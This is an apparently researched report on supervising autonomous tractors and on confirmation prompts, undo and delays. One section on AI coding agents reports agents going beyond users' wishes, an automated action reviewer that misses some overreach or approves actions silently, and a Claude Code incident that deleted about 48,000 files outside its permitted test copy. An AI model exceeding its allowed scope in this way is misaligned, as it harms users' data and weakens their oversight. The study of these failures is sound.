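The commercial reason to give each supervisor more machines is strong. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, cites orchard tests in which one person supervising several tractors achieved 30% higher productivity than manual driving. In 2022 Deere allowed one autonomous tractor in a field at a time and planned to allow more, according to Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022). In *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage*, Deere now advertises that one person can manage several machines, but it gives no maximum.

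A rough limit comes from the time each stop takes. If a supervisor has N tractors, each stops s times an hour and each decision takes t minutes, the supervisor spends

N × s × t

minutes of every hour on decisions. With five tractors, four stops an hour and 23 seconds per decision, that is less than eight minutes. If each decision takes two minutes, it is 40 minutes, and eight tractors would require 64 minutes of work in every hour.

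In practice, a supervisor would fall behind well before that, because stops come in bunches. Reichenberger (2025), in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, reports that farmers now lay out their fields so that tractors drive with or against the wind, because debris blowing across a tractor's path makes it stop. Zima adds that a tractor with the wind behind it can stop and restart repeatedly. A gust may therefore stop all five tractors at once. With four other tractors waiting, the supervisor is likely to spend less time on each picture, so adding tractors can make every decision less safe.

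### How often a supervisor releases a machine wrongly

Suppose five tractors each stop four times an hour, and one stop in 1,000 is for a person. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. The supervisor makes 20 decisions an hour and comes across a person once in 50 hours:

1,000 ÷ 20 = 50

If the supervisor wrongly releases the tractor in 2% of those cases, there is one wrong release in 2,500 hours:

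50 ÷ 0.02 = 2,500

A farmer who supervises for 500 hours a year would make this error about once in five years. A hundred such farmers would make about 20 wrong releases a year. Most might cause no injury, because the tractor's sensors could stop it again or the person could walk away. But a collapsed worker couldn't move out of the way, and the release may have set the tractor to ignore the object that made it stop.

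Supervisors get almost no useful feedback. A supervisor who released every tractor without looking would be right 999 times in 1,000, and could easily work for a week before a person appeared. A good record over a few hundred stops is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor is careful.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

A second reviewer seems to offer a large improvement. If each misses 2% of people and both must agree before the tractor restarts, multiplication gives

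0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04%. That would mean one wrong release in 125,000 hours instead of 2,500. But the calculation assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, and they are looking at the same picture.

Suppose that leaves completely hide the person in 1% of the pictures that contain one, and that each reviewer misses about 1% of the others through inattention. Each reviewer still misses about 2% overall. Both miss all of the hidden people and about 0.01% of the rest, so their combined miss rate is 1.01%. The second reviewer therefore cuts wrong releases by about half, to one in roughly 5,000 hours, rather than by a factor of 50, and a third would make almost no further difference.

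A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same picture may also look less carefully. If each reviewer wrongly suspects a hazard in 5% of harmless pictures, adding a second reviewer raises needless calls to the farmer from one an hour to nearly two.

Different evidence would help the reviewers more. A view from another camera might show a leg behind the plant, and a thermal image might show body heat. Video from the seconds before the stop could show a man walking into the maize, even if he is invisible in all five pictures taken afterwards. Somebody could also phone the farm and ask where everyone is.

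### Why people miss rare targets

The assumed 2% may be too low, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. The volunteers gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

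In the tractor example, only one picture in 1,000 contains a person. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) studied items about as rare, using data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players had to look for many kinds of forbidden item at once, so the result probably exaggerates the difficulty for a supervisor looking for a person.

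A tractor's pictures also usually centre on one suspicious object, whereas a suitcase holds many objects to search through. But the people in the tractor's pictures are ones the software failed to recognise. The luggage experiments are good evidence that searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, but they can't supply a miss rate for tractor supervisors.

Whether remote release is sensible depends heavily on the miss rate. Suppose one wrong release in ten injures somebody, and a visit to the tractor costs as much as the needless stop in the earlier example. A visit is then worth its cost if the chance of injury is above the same 1 in 50,000.

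| People the supervisor misses | Time between wrong releases | Chance of injury when the supervisor sees nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 hours | 1 in 500,000 |
| 7% | about 710 hours | about 1 in 140,000 |
| 20% | 250 hours | 1 in 50,000 |
| 30% | about 170 hours | about 1 in 33,000 |

Under these assumptions, it makes sense to let a supervisor release the tractor remotely if they miss 2% of people. If they miss 30%, someone should go to the tractor after every stop, even when the pictures look clear.

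Researchers disagree about how often people miss rare targets because they fail to notice them. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many participants had noticed the target but answered too quickly. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these errors. This is a reason to have the tractor wait a few seconds after a release, so that the supervisor can cancel it. The delay would not help a supervisor who never noticed the person.

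*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that several remedies for missed rare targets failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. A control centre could provide this practice by mixing old pictures of people into its operators' work. A farmer in a combine would have less patience for test pictures, especially since people already respond less to alerts after repeated harmless ones.

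Better detection software would also help the supervisor. If it removed nine-tenths of the false stops in the example, the supervisor would still see a person once in 50 hours, but in about one picture in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The supervisor would also have ten times as long to look at each picture.

### Getting the supervisor's attention

Supervisors have to notice an alert before they can judge a picture. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann tested two kinds of warning on 25 people at the University of Manitoba (*Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, 2025). The participants sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory and searched the internet for answers to farming questions while a second screen showed a simulated sprayer. When a fault occurred, they received a visual warning with either a sound or a vibration on the wrist, and pressed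 a button when they noticed it.

In her thesis, *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Ezeagba (2025) found that participants responded faster to the visual warning with vibration in quiet conditions. There was no significant difference when recorded machine noise played in the cab. Average response times for the vibrating version were 2.46 seconds in quiet and 2.45 seconds in noise. Ezeagba suggests that noise may have overloaded the participants' hearing, but this doesn't explain why vibration had a clear advantage in quiet.

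Other results from the same university make it hard to say which warning is best. In an earlier comparison of seven types of warning, which Mann and colleagues summarise, participants also responded fastest to the visual warning with vibration, but the advantage was statistically significant only with tractor noise. Ezeagba's thesis reports that participants without farming experience responded faster to the visual warning with sound. Designers don't have to choose between sound and vibration, because a phone can light up, ring and vibrate at the same time.

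A fraction of a second makes little difference once a tractor has stopped, but it matters more if the warning concerns a fault on a machine that is still moving. At 3 metres a second, a tractor travels more than 7 metres in the 2.46 seconds that participants took to press the button, without first having to work out what was wrong.

### Whether live video helps

Two other Manitoba experiments reached nearly opposite conclusions about live video. Nunoo asked 20 people with no farming experience to find staged faults on a sprayer, such as a clogged nozzle or a boom at the wrong height. Each person completed two trials of about ten minutes, with eight faults per trial. One trial provided graphical indicators and a forward view, and the other added video of the left and right booms.

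Participants identified 150 of 160 faults correctly (94%) with the extra video and 126 of 160 (79%) without it. The thesis concludes that video also made responses faster, but participants took 3.00 seconds to respond with it and 2.86 seconds without, which was not a significant difference. The improvement in accuracy is more convincing, although the statistical test treated all 320 answers as independent when they came from only 20 people.

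In a 2017 experiment (Panfilov and Mann, 2018), live video mattered less than the indicators. By the end, the 17 participants were spending 70% of their time looking at the indicators. They identified 84% of the faults correctly with video and 93% without it. When a fault was visible only in the video, they detected clogged nozzles about a third of the time and never noticed that the sprayer had left its path.

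The pace of the task may explain much of the difference. Participants in 2017 had to find five or six faults in about two minutes, so looking at the video could make them miss a gauge. In 2025 they had ten minutes for eight faults. The earlier experiment also put four camera pictures on one screen, while the later one gave each boom its own monitor. People who found 93% of faults without video also had less to gain from it than people who found 79%. Several things changed at once, so the two experiments can't show which mattered most.

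Both experiments studied sprayer faults, which a sensor can often measure directly, as when an indicator shows that a tank is nearly empty. A supervisor deciding whether a shape in the maize is a person has no such gauge and usually relies mainly on pictures. Most participants in both experiments wanted video on demand instead of all the time, which suits a machine that needs help only when it stops. Mann and colleagues describe an orchard system in which the supervisor looked at the video after a tractor had stopped, then either released the tractor or sent a worker to remove the obstacle.

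In another Manitoba test, people found frisbees on the soil easiest to detect when the camera pointed 30 degrees below horizontal. At that angle, a camera 1.5 metres high points at the ground only 2.6 metres ahead. This view helps the supervisor check what lies directly in front of a stopped tractor, but the supervisor also needs a more level view to look for anyone walking towards it.

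## Confirmation prompts: which errors they catch and why they lose force

A confirmation prompt is a request for a second, deliberate act before a machine carries out a command, such as a supervisor tapping "continue" after looking at a tractor's pictures. Computers have used these prompts for decades, such as before a user deletes a file or prescribes a drug, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from offices and hospitals. That evidence is still useful to designers of farm machines because prompts tend to fail for reasons that have more to do with people than with the machine.

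### Slips and mistakes

The psychologist Donald Norman set out a theory of slips (unintended actions) in his 1981 paper *Categorization of Action Slips*. The psychologist James Reason developed the distinction between slips and mistakes (wrong intentions) in his 1990 book *Human Error*.

Suppose a farmer has one driverless tractor in the north field and another in the south field. He makes a slip if he means to start the northern one but taps the southern one, which is next to it on the screen. He makes a mistake if he taps the northern one as intended but wrongly believes that a farmhand who was mending a fence in that field has gone home.

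If a farmer selects the wrong tractor, the prompt "Start the tractor in the south field?" can catch the slip, because the words conflict with what he has in mind. "Are you sure?" is much less likely to catch it, because he is sure that he wants to start a tractor. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman makes the same point about somebody deleting the wrong file, who confirms that they want to delete a file without checking which one they chose.

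Neither prompt is likely to catch the mistake. The farmer wants to start the tractor in the north field, so a prompt that names that field matches his intention. He needs either new information, such as a camera picture of the farmhand, or a question that makes him realise he doesn't know where the farmhand is.

Reason further separates slips from lapses, in which somebody forgets a step, and distinguishes mistakes made by following a rule from mistakes made in unfamiliar situations.

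| Error | Example | What a prompt can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The farmer taps the wrong tractor | Catch it, if the prompt names the tractor and the farmer reads it |
| Lapse | The farmer forgets to close the field gate | Catch it, if the prompt mentions the gate |
| Rule-based mistake | Afternoon stops have always been dust, so the farmer assumes this one is too | Little, unless the prompt shows how this stop differs |
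| Knowledge-based mistake | A new user thinks the tractor will wait for a person to move away | Catch it, if the prompt explains what the tractor will do next |

### How confirming becomes a habit

Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in his 2000 book *The Humane Interface* that routine prompts fail to catch even slips. People can give conscious attention to only one thing at a time, and they perform well-practised sequences without thinking about each step. If a command always needs the same answer, giving that answer becomes part of the sequence. Someone who deletes files all day soon presses "delete" and "enter" as a single gesture.

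Once confirming becomes automatic, the prompt no longer interrupts the action. A person who selects the wrong file has already confirmed the deletion by the time they look at its name. This is a serious weakness because slips are most common in practised work, which is also where this habit develops.

Raskin considered prompts that stop users from answering out of habit by demanding an unpredictable response, such as typing a particular word backwards. He objected that users would concentrate on the puzzle and forget the decision. He thought an effective prompt had to be annoying, because it stops working once people become comfortable with it. He preferred to let people undo an action.

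Raskin's objection is weaker if answering the prompt is part of making the decision. A farmer who has to type "south field" is at least thinking about which field he has chosen. The objection also assumes that the right answer is nearly always "yes". If one command in four were wrong, people would have a good reason to keep reading the prompts.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt saves more than it costs if

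p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the prompt catches the error, L is the loss if it doesn't, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose somebody performs 10,000 actions a year and spends three seconds confirming each one. The prompts take 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours. If ten of the actions are wrong and each error wastes two hours, prompts that catch half of the errors save ten hours, slightly more than they take. Prompts that catch a tenth save only two hours. The prompts break even if they catch about 42% of the errors.

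The person could instead confirm only the riskiest actions. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions account for eight of the ten errors, and people catch half of the errors when prompts are rare but only a tenth when every action has a prompt.

| | Prompt for every action | Prompt for the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors covered | 10 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 1 | 4 |
| Time saved | 2 hours | 8 hours |
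| Time spent answering | 8.3 hours | 10 minutes |

In this example, the extra 9,800 prompts make the person worse off even before counting the time it takes to answer them. They cover two more errors but weaken the protection against the other eight. A designer who is thinking about adding a prompt should therefore use a stricter condition:

p × d × L > c + kS

Here S is the total loss at stake in the actions that already have prompts, and k is how much one more prompt lowers the chance of catching each error in those actions. In the example, S is 16 hours, and the chance falls by 40 percentage points over 9,800 prompts. Each extra prompt therefore adds an expected loss of about 2.4 seconds from missed errors to the three seconds it takes to answer. It saves about 0.15 seconds on average.

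A team that adds a confirmation prompt to its own feature can point to the errors the prompt might catch. The prompt also makes users less attentive to every other prompt they see, but this effect is hard to notice, and designers rarely face the consequences themselves.

### What happens to attention

Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a signal that is repeated without consequence, starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning, and fell further after that.

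Using brain imaging, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same decline for pictures of ordinary software, although it was stronger for warnings. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. If they are right, telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much.

In the most thorough of these studies, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time, and rated how severe they were. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, with a symbol, a red background, a wiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in new pictures of ordinary software to tell habituation from tiredness.

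An eye tracker counted how many times people's eyes came to rest on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Within a day, it fell about a third more slowly when the warning's appearance changed. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper on five-day habituation, reports that varied warnings kept their advantage all week.

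The scanner experiment was unrealistic because participants lay in a scanner, saw 160 warnings a day and had nothing to lose by ignoring them. Vance, Jenkins and their colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment, in which people saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day as they installed phone apps. That rate is closer to what a farmer with a reliable tractor might see. Even so, people heeded the warnings substantially less often by the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's summary, reports that small changes in appearance led users to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

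### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe by computer receive alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are careless. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode about 73% of the alerts for allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and the researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. If that share applies to these alerts, doctors rightly dismissed about 44% of them and wrongly dismissed about 29%. The appropriate share varied widely by type of alert, and was only about 2% when the alert suggested a different drug because of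 a patient's kidney function.

In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that the clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more, especially when the alerts were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of one newly introduced alert did not decline over time, so how often the same alert repeats may matter more than how long a clinician has used the system. This suggests that if a tractor repeatedly stops for the same patch of dust, its supervisor could stop paying attention within an afternoon.

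### Prompts that vary or require typing

Changing a prompt's colour gets people to look at it again, but they may still not read it. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested reading more directly by having people respond to the same dialog box many times, then changing the information in it. Vance and colleagues report that only 14% noticed the change immediately. They also describe a follow-up in which showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

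Some versions in the 2013 study made people interact with the important text before they could continue, such as by typing it out or moving the mouse across it. People who saw these versions made an informed decision two to three times as often as those who saw the ordinary box. This is good evidence that prompts requiring a response tied to their content can remain effective when repeated, at least for the length of an online experiment.

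GitHub, a site where programmers store code, uses this approach by requiring owners to type a project's name before they can delete it. Typing is worth the trouble for a rare and serious action. Suppose that, in the earlier example, typing takes ten seconds instead of three and raises the share of errors caught from half to 70%. For the 200 riskiest actions, it would take another 23 minutes a year and save another 3.2 hours. For all 10,000 actions, it would take nearly 28 hours, which is more time than would be lost to the errors themselves.

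Making a prompt hard to get past can also cause harm. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Doctors did what the alert recommended 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. However, the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

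### How people answer AI agents

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from AI agents that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents request the user's approval before a step that could do damage. The user is in a similar position to someone supervising a tractor, because nearly all the requests are harmless and the dangerous one may look much like the others.

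Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, could develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These rates can't show how careful the users were, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

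Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the earlier example, prompts with a 13.6% chance of catching an error would save 2.7 hours a year but take up 8.3 hours.

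The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files, because nothing they owned was at risk. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The decline could also have appeared because careless testers worked faster and so reached 50 requests more often. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an automatic check the default.

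Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The company treats this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Closer examination is probably part of the explanation, but users can also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer to do the job differently.

In a smaller experiment, people did much better at catching unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the unwanted ones.

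Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 requests, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. The last difference fits the finding that people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The unwanted actions were also less clear-cut. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been happy for it to do so.

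Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would take 22 hours. The ten errors in the earlier example add up to only 20 lost hours, so even prompts that caught every error would take more time than they saved. Participants also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required, which the simple condition does not account for.

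### What experience changes

Experienced users approve more without looking, but they don't necessarily stop supervising. New Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says experienced users do this about twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to be replacing advance approval with watching. That can work if they notice a problem before it causes damage, which is easier with a half-written program than with a moving tractor.

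Users' own accounts also suggest that attention declines. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The true share who had become less careful may be higher, because people don't always notice that they have stopped reading. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

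In the same survey, about 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. People therefore pay more attention to serious prompts when they can recognise them, which is some reason for optimism.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records from about seven months of 2025, in which 400 programmers reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the programmers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each programmer's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

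Habituation is one explanation for the rise in approvals, but the code may also have improved, which would justify the rise. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They found that the size of the changes stayed about the same, and that approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rate rose. This is consistent with habituation, but also with an improvement in the code, since good code needs fewer comments.

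Some prompts give even a careful user too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A supervisor who receives five blurred pictures and a "continue" button has a similar problem.

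### How developers have reduced the number of requests

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, have both concluded that their agents should ask users for permission less often. Many users had already reduced the prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some time turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python". That permission lets the agent run almost any program, so too many prompts can leave a user with less protection than a few would.

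Setting a boundary in advance can reduce the number of requests. In a "sandbox", which resembles a tractor's operating zone, the agent can work freely on certain files but needs permission to reach the rest of the computer or most of the internet. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. A tired user may still approve a request to run something outside the sandbox, and the boundary doesn't prevent damage inside it.

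Both companies then added a second AI program to review actions that the boundary doesn't cover. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The second program reviews the other 720, approving 713 and rejecting seven. The agent finds a safer method for four of the seven and stops to prompt the user about the other three, so the user answers three prompts where previously there would have been 720. In tests with artificial examples, the program rejected about 90% of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's wishes.

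Anthropic launched a similar system, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for many Claude Code users in August. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a tester check every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

The automatic check does less well on subtler errors. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic describes auto mode as a poor substitute for careful human review of critical systems and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

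These results don't transfer easily to tractors. A program that reviews a computer command can check the whole command, but one that reviews a tractor's pictures is limited, like a second human reviewer, to what the cameras recorded.

A confirmation prompt can also cover a larger decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents request approval for a whole plan instead of each step. This gives people one substantial question to think about, but they have to answer it before anything has gone wrong. A farmer could approve a day's route in the same way, but wouldn't know at that point who would walk into the field later.

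Letting users write their own rules has been less successful. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They answered fewer requests than the group that had to approve everything, 10.9 compared with 18, but approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

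Asking for confirmation less often can also leave users unsure when they will be asked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in May and June. With Claude set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved an action, such as creating a draft email, without telling the user. A draft is harmless, but a user who expects to approve every action may not watch for actions that proceed without their approval.

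### Where prompts are still useful

Prompts have benefits that experiments on catching errors don't measure. A recorded confirmation shows who released a tractor and what information they had, which would help determine who was responsible for an accident. Holding that person responsible is fair only if the prompt gave them enough information and time to decide.

New users also learn from prompts what a command does. Somebody who has never used a driverless tractor may not know that "continue" makes it ignore the object it stopped for. A prompt that explains this can prevent a knowledge-based mistake, and a first-time user hasn't yet learned to dismiss it. The explanation could become shorter after the first few uses, so that users don't start clicking through it without reading.

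A rare prompt also costs very little. A farmer who starts a tractor four times a day on 200 days a year would spend 40 minutes a year on three-second prompts. If an hour of the farmer's time is worth $30, each prompt costs 2.5 cents. Suppose that one start in 100,000 would seriously injure somebody, that the injury costs $5 million, as in the earlier example of an emergency stop, and that the prompt catches only 5% of these cases. It is then worth

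1/100,000 × 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $2.50

or a hundred times its cost. A prompt before starting a dangerous machine can therefore be worthwhile even if people hardly ever read it properly. But at that rate it would still let 19 out of 20 dangerous starts go ahead, so a manufacturer that adds one needs the same sensors, alarms and lockout switches as before.

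## Undo, delay and recovery from mistakes

People who answer a confirmation prompt have to find the error before they act, but many errors are easier to notice afterwards. Designers can instead let people act at once and undo the action if it was wrong. This works well for files and settings but much less well for tractors, because the worst harm a tractor does is permanent.

### The case for undo

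Jef Raskin preferred undo to routine prompts, and his son Aza, also an interface designer, set out the argument in A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. Aza wrote that people who confirm out of habit often realise a split second too late that they have thrown away their work. He thought louder warnings would make things worse because people hurry to get rid of them. He preferred Gmail's approach, which lets users reverse a deletion immediately and keeps the message in the trash for anyone who realises later.

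Hospital records give some support to this argument. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that clinicians in one large health system placed 21.4 million electronic orders in a year and cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes. More than half of the cancellations made within 12 hours came in the first 30 minutes.

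Spector and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 66% of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors. Records of cancelled orders also leave out errors nobody noticed, so they can't show what share of all errors people catch.

Undo has another advantage, which is that it takes time only when something has gone wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a year, prompts that caught one error in ten took more time than they saved. Suppose the person has an undo button instead, notices half of the ten two-hour errors in time and needs a minute to reverse each one. The saving is

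10 × 0.5 × (120 − 1) = 595 minutes

or 9.9 hours, and the correct actions take no longer than before.

Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, goes further and argues that confirmation boxes shouldn't exist anywhere, because he has never seen anybody click "No". That is too strong, since Anthropic's paid testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. If nobody can reverse an act, a one-in-seven chance of preventing it may well be worth the three seconds a prompt takes.

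### What undo needs

Undo works only if the system has saved the earlier state, the effect has not yet spread and somebody notices the error in time. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested files, a database and three web browsers, and found that recovery depended on what the software had saved and what had changed since. If mapping software overwrites an old field boundary without keeping a copy, an undo button cannot restore it.

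Restoring what a command changed may not reverse its effects elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, gives the example of a programmer who publishes a faulty file and then restores the file on one computer, while other people still have the published copy. A reader of Aza Raskin's article raised a related problem with a text editor that several people use at once. If one person deletes a paragraph and another types in the gap, it is unclear what undo should do. Two farmers who share a field map could have the same problem if one restores an old boundary after the other has planned a route around the new one.

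A crushed leg meets only one of these conditions, which is that people notice it quickly. Spraying and cutting can't be undone either. A sprayer with a 24-metre boom moving at 3 metres a second covers 72 square metres every second. At 200 litres a hectare, five seconds in the wrong field puts about 7 litres of spray on the ground. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex text) requires that operators be able to stop spraying immediately, which limits the error but does not reverse it. A combine with a 9-metre header moving at 2 metres a second cuts more than 1,000 square metres of wheat a minute, and the farmer can't reverse this if the wheat isn't ripe.

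Many other farm commands are reversible, at least until the machine has acted on them:

| Command | What the farmer can restore | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a new route | The old route | Ground the machine has already worked |
| Change the working depth | The old setting | Soil worked at the wrong depth |
| Pause a job | The job, from where it stopped | The time lost |
| Move a boundary | The old boundary, if the software kept it | Anything the machine did outside it |

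Reversing a safe command can be dangerous. Undoing a pause makes the tractor move, so an "undo" button next to the message "job paused" acts as a start button and needs the same checks. Undoing a change of route could send the tractor back towards a person it was steering around.

### Between a prompt and an undo

A cancellable delay holds a command for a set time so that someone can withdraw it. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, delays some deletions by 48 hours. A tractor could similarly sound an alarm and show a ten-second countdown after a supervisor taps "continue". With 30 restarts a day, the countdowns would take five minutes, and the supervisor wouldn't have to answer any further prompts.

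Ten seconds is long enough to catch many slips, such as tapping the wrong tractor, but often too short to catch mistakes, which people may not discover until they learn something new. The alarm helps catch some mistakes because it also alerts anyone near the machine. The Machinery Regulation's general rule is that when a start needs a warning, people in danger must have time to get away or prevent the start. A button on the tractor that cancels the countdown would let them prevent it.

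A preview shows the effect of a command before the command runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "dry-run mode", in which an AI agent simulates its plan and shows the user what would change. Similarly, a farmer can check a planned route on a map and may notice that it crosses a pond. John Deere's *Display and CommandARM™ Simulator* lets operators learn to set up and adjust equipment before the season starts, without using a machine.

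A route preview can't show a farmhand who will walk into the field an hour later, and any preview can be wrong if its software is wrong. In September 2026, the programming agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its instructions limited it to a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the error to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder appear in a second place. A preview that listed the files' real locations would have exposed the error, but one that misread the link in the same way would have listed only the test copy.

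The agent deleted about 466 files a second, so a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600. If the agent had deleted ten files and then paused while the user checked the result, the user would have lost only ten.

A tractor could creep forward at 0.3 metres a second for its first five metres, with an alarm sounding. With the half-second delay and the stronger brakes of the earlier examples, it would need only 17 cm to stop. It would take 17 seconds to cover the five metres, compared with two seconds at a working speed of 2.5 metres a second. A slow start gives less protection to somebody near the PTO, because even a slowly turning shaft can catch a sleeve, so the alarm has to sound before the shaft turns.

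With staged permission, a user gives a machine more freedom one step at a time. A John Deere guide to automated balers describes three settings:

1. With automation off, the baler sends the tractor no commands.
2. At level 1, the baler can operate the tractor's hydraulics to open its gate and unload a wrapped bale.
3. At level 2, it can also slow and stop the tractor when the bale reaches a preset size.

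Even at level 2, the operator must start the tractor moving forward before the baler can speed it up again. A farmer who trusts the gate control but not the speed control can stay at level 1. In software, a user might let an agent read files at first, then edit copies, and edit the originals only after it has done well with the copies.

Permission can also depend on who gives the command and from where. John Deere lets remote users change settings on a machine's display, but says the tool is not meant for adjusting the machine's motion. Monarch Tractor restricts its driverless mode to authorised people, who must tell a coordinator before they start. None of these limits depends on someone reading a prompt carefully, but a user may raise a permission for one job and forget to lower it.

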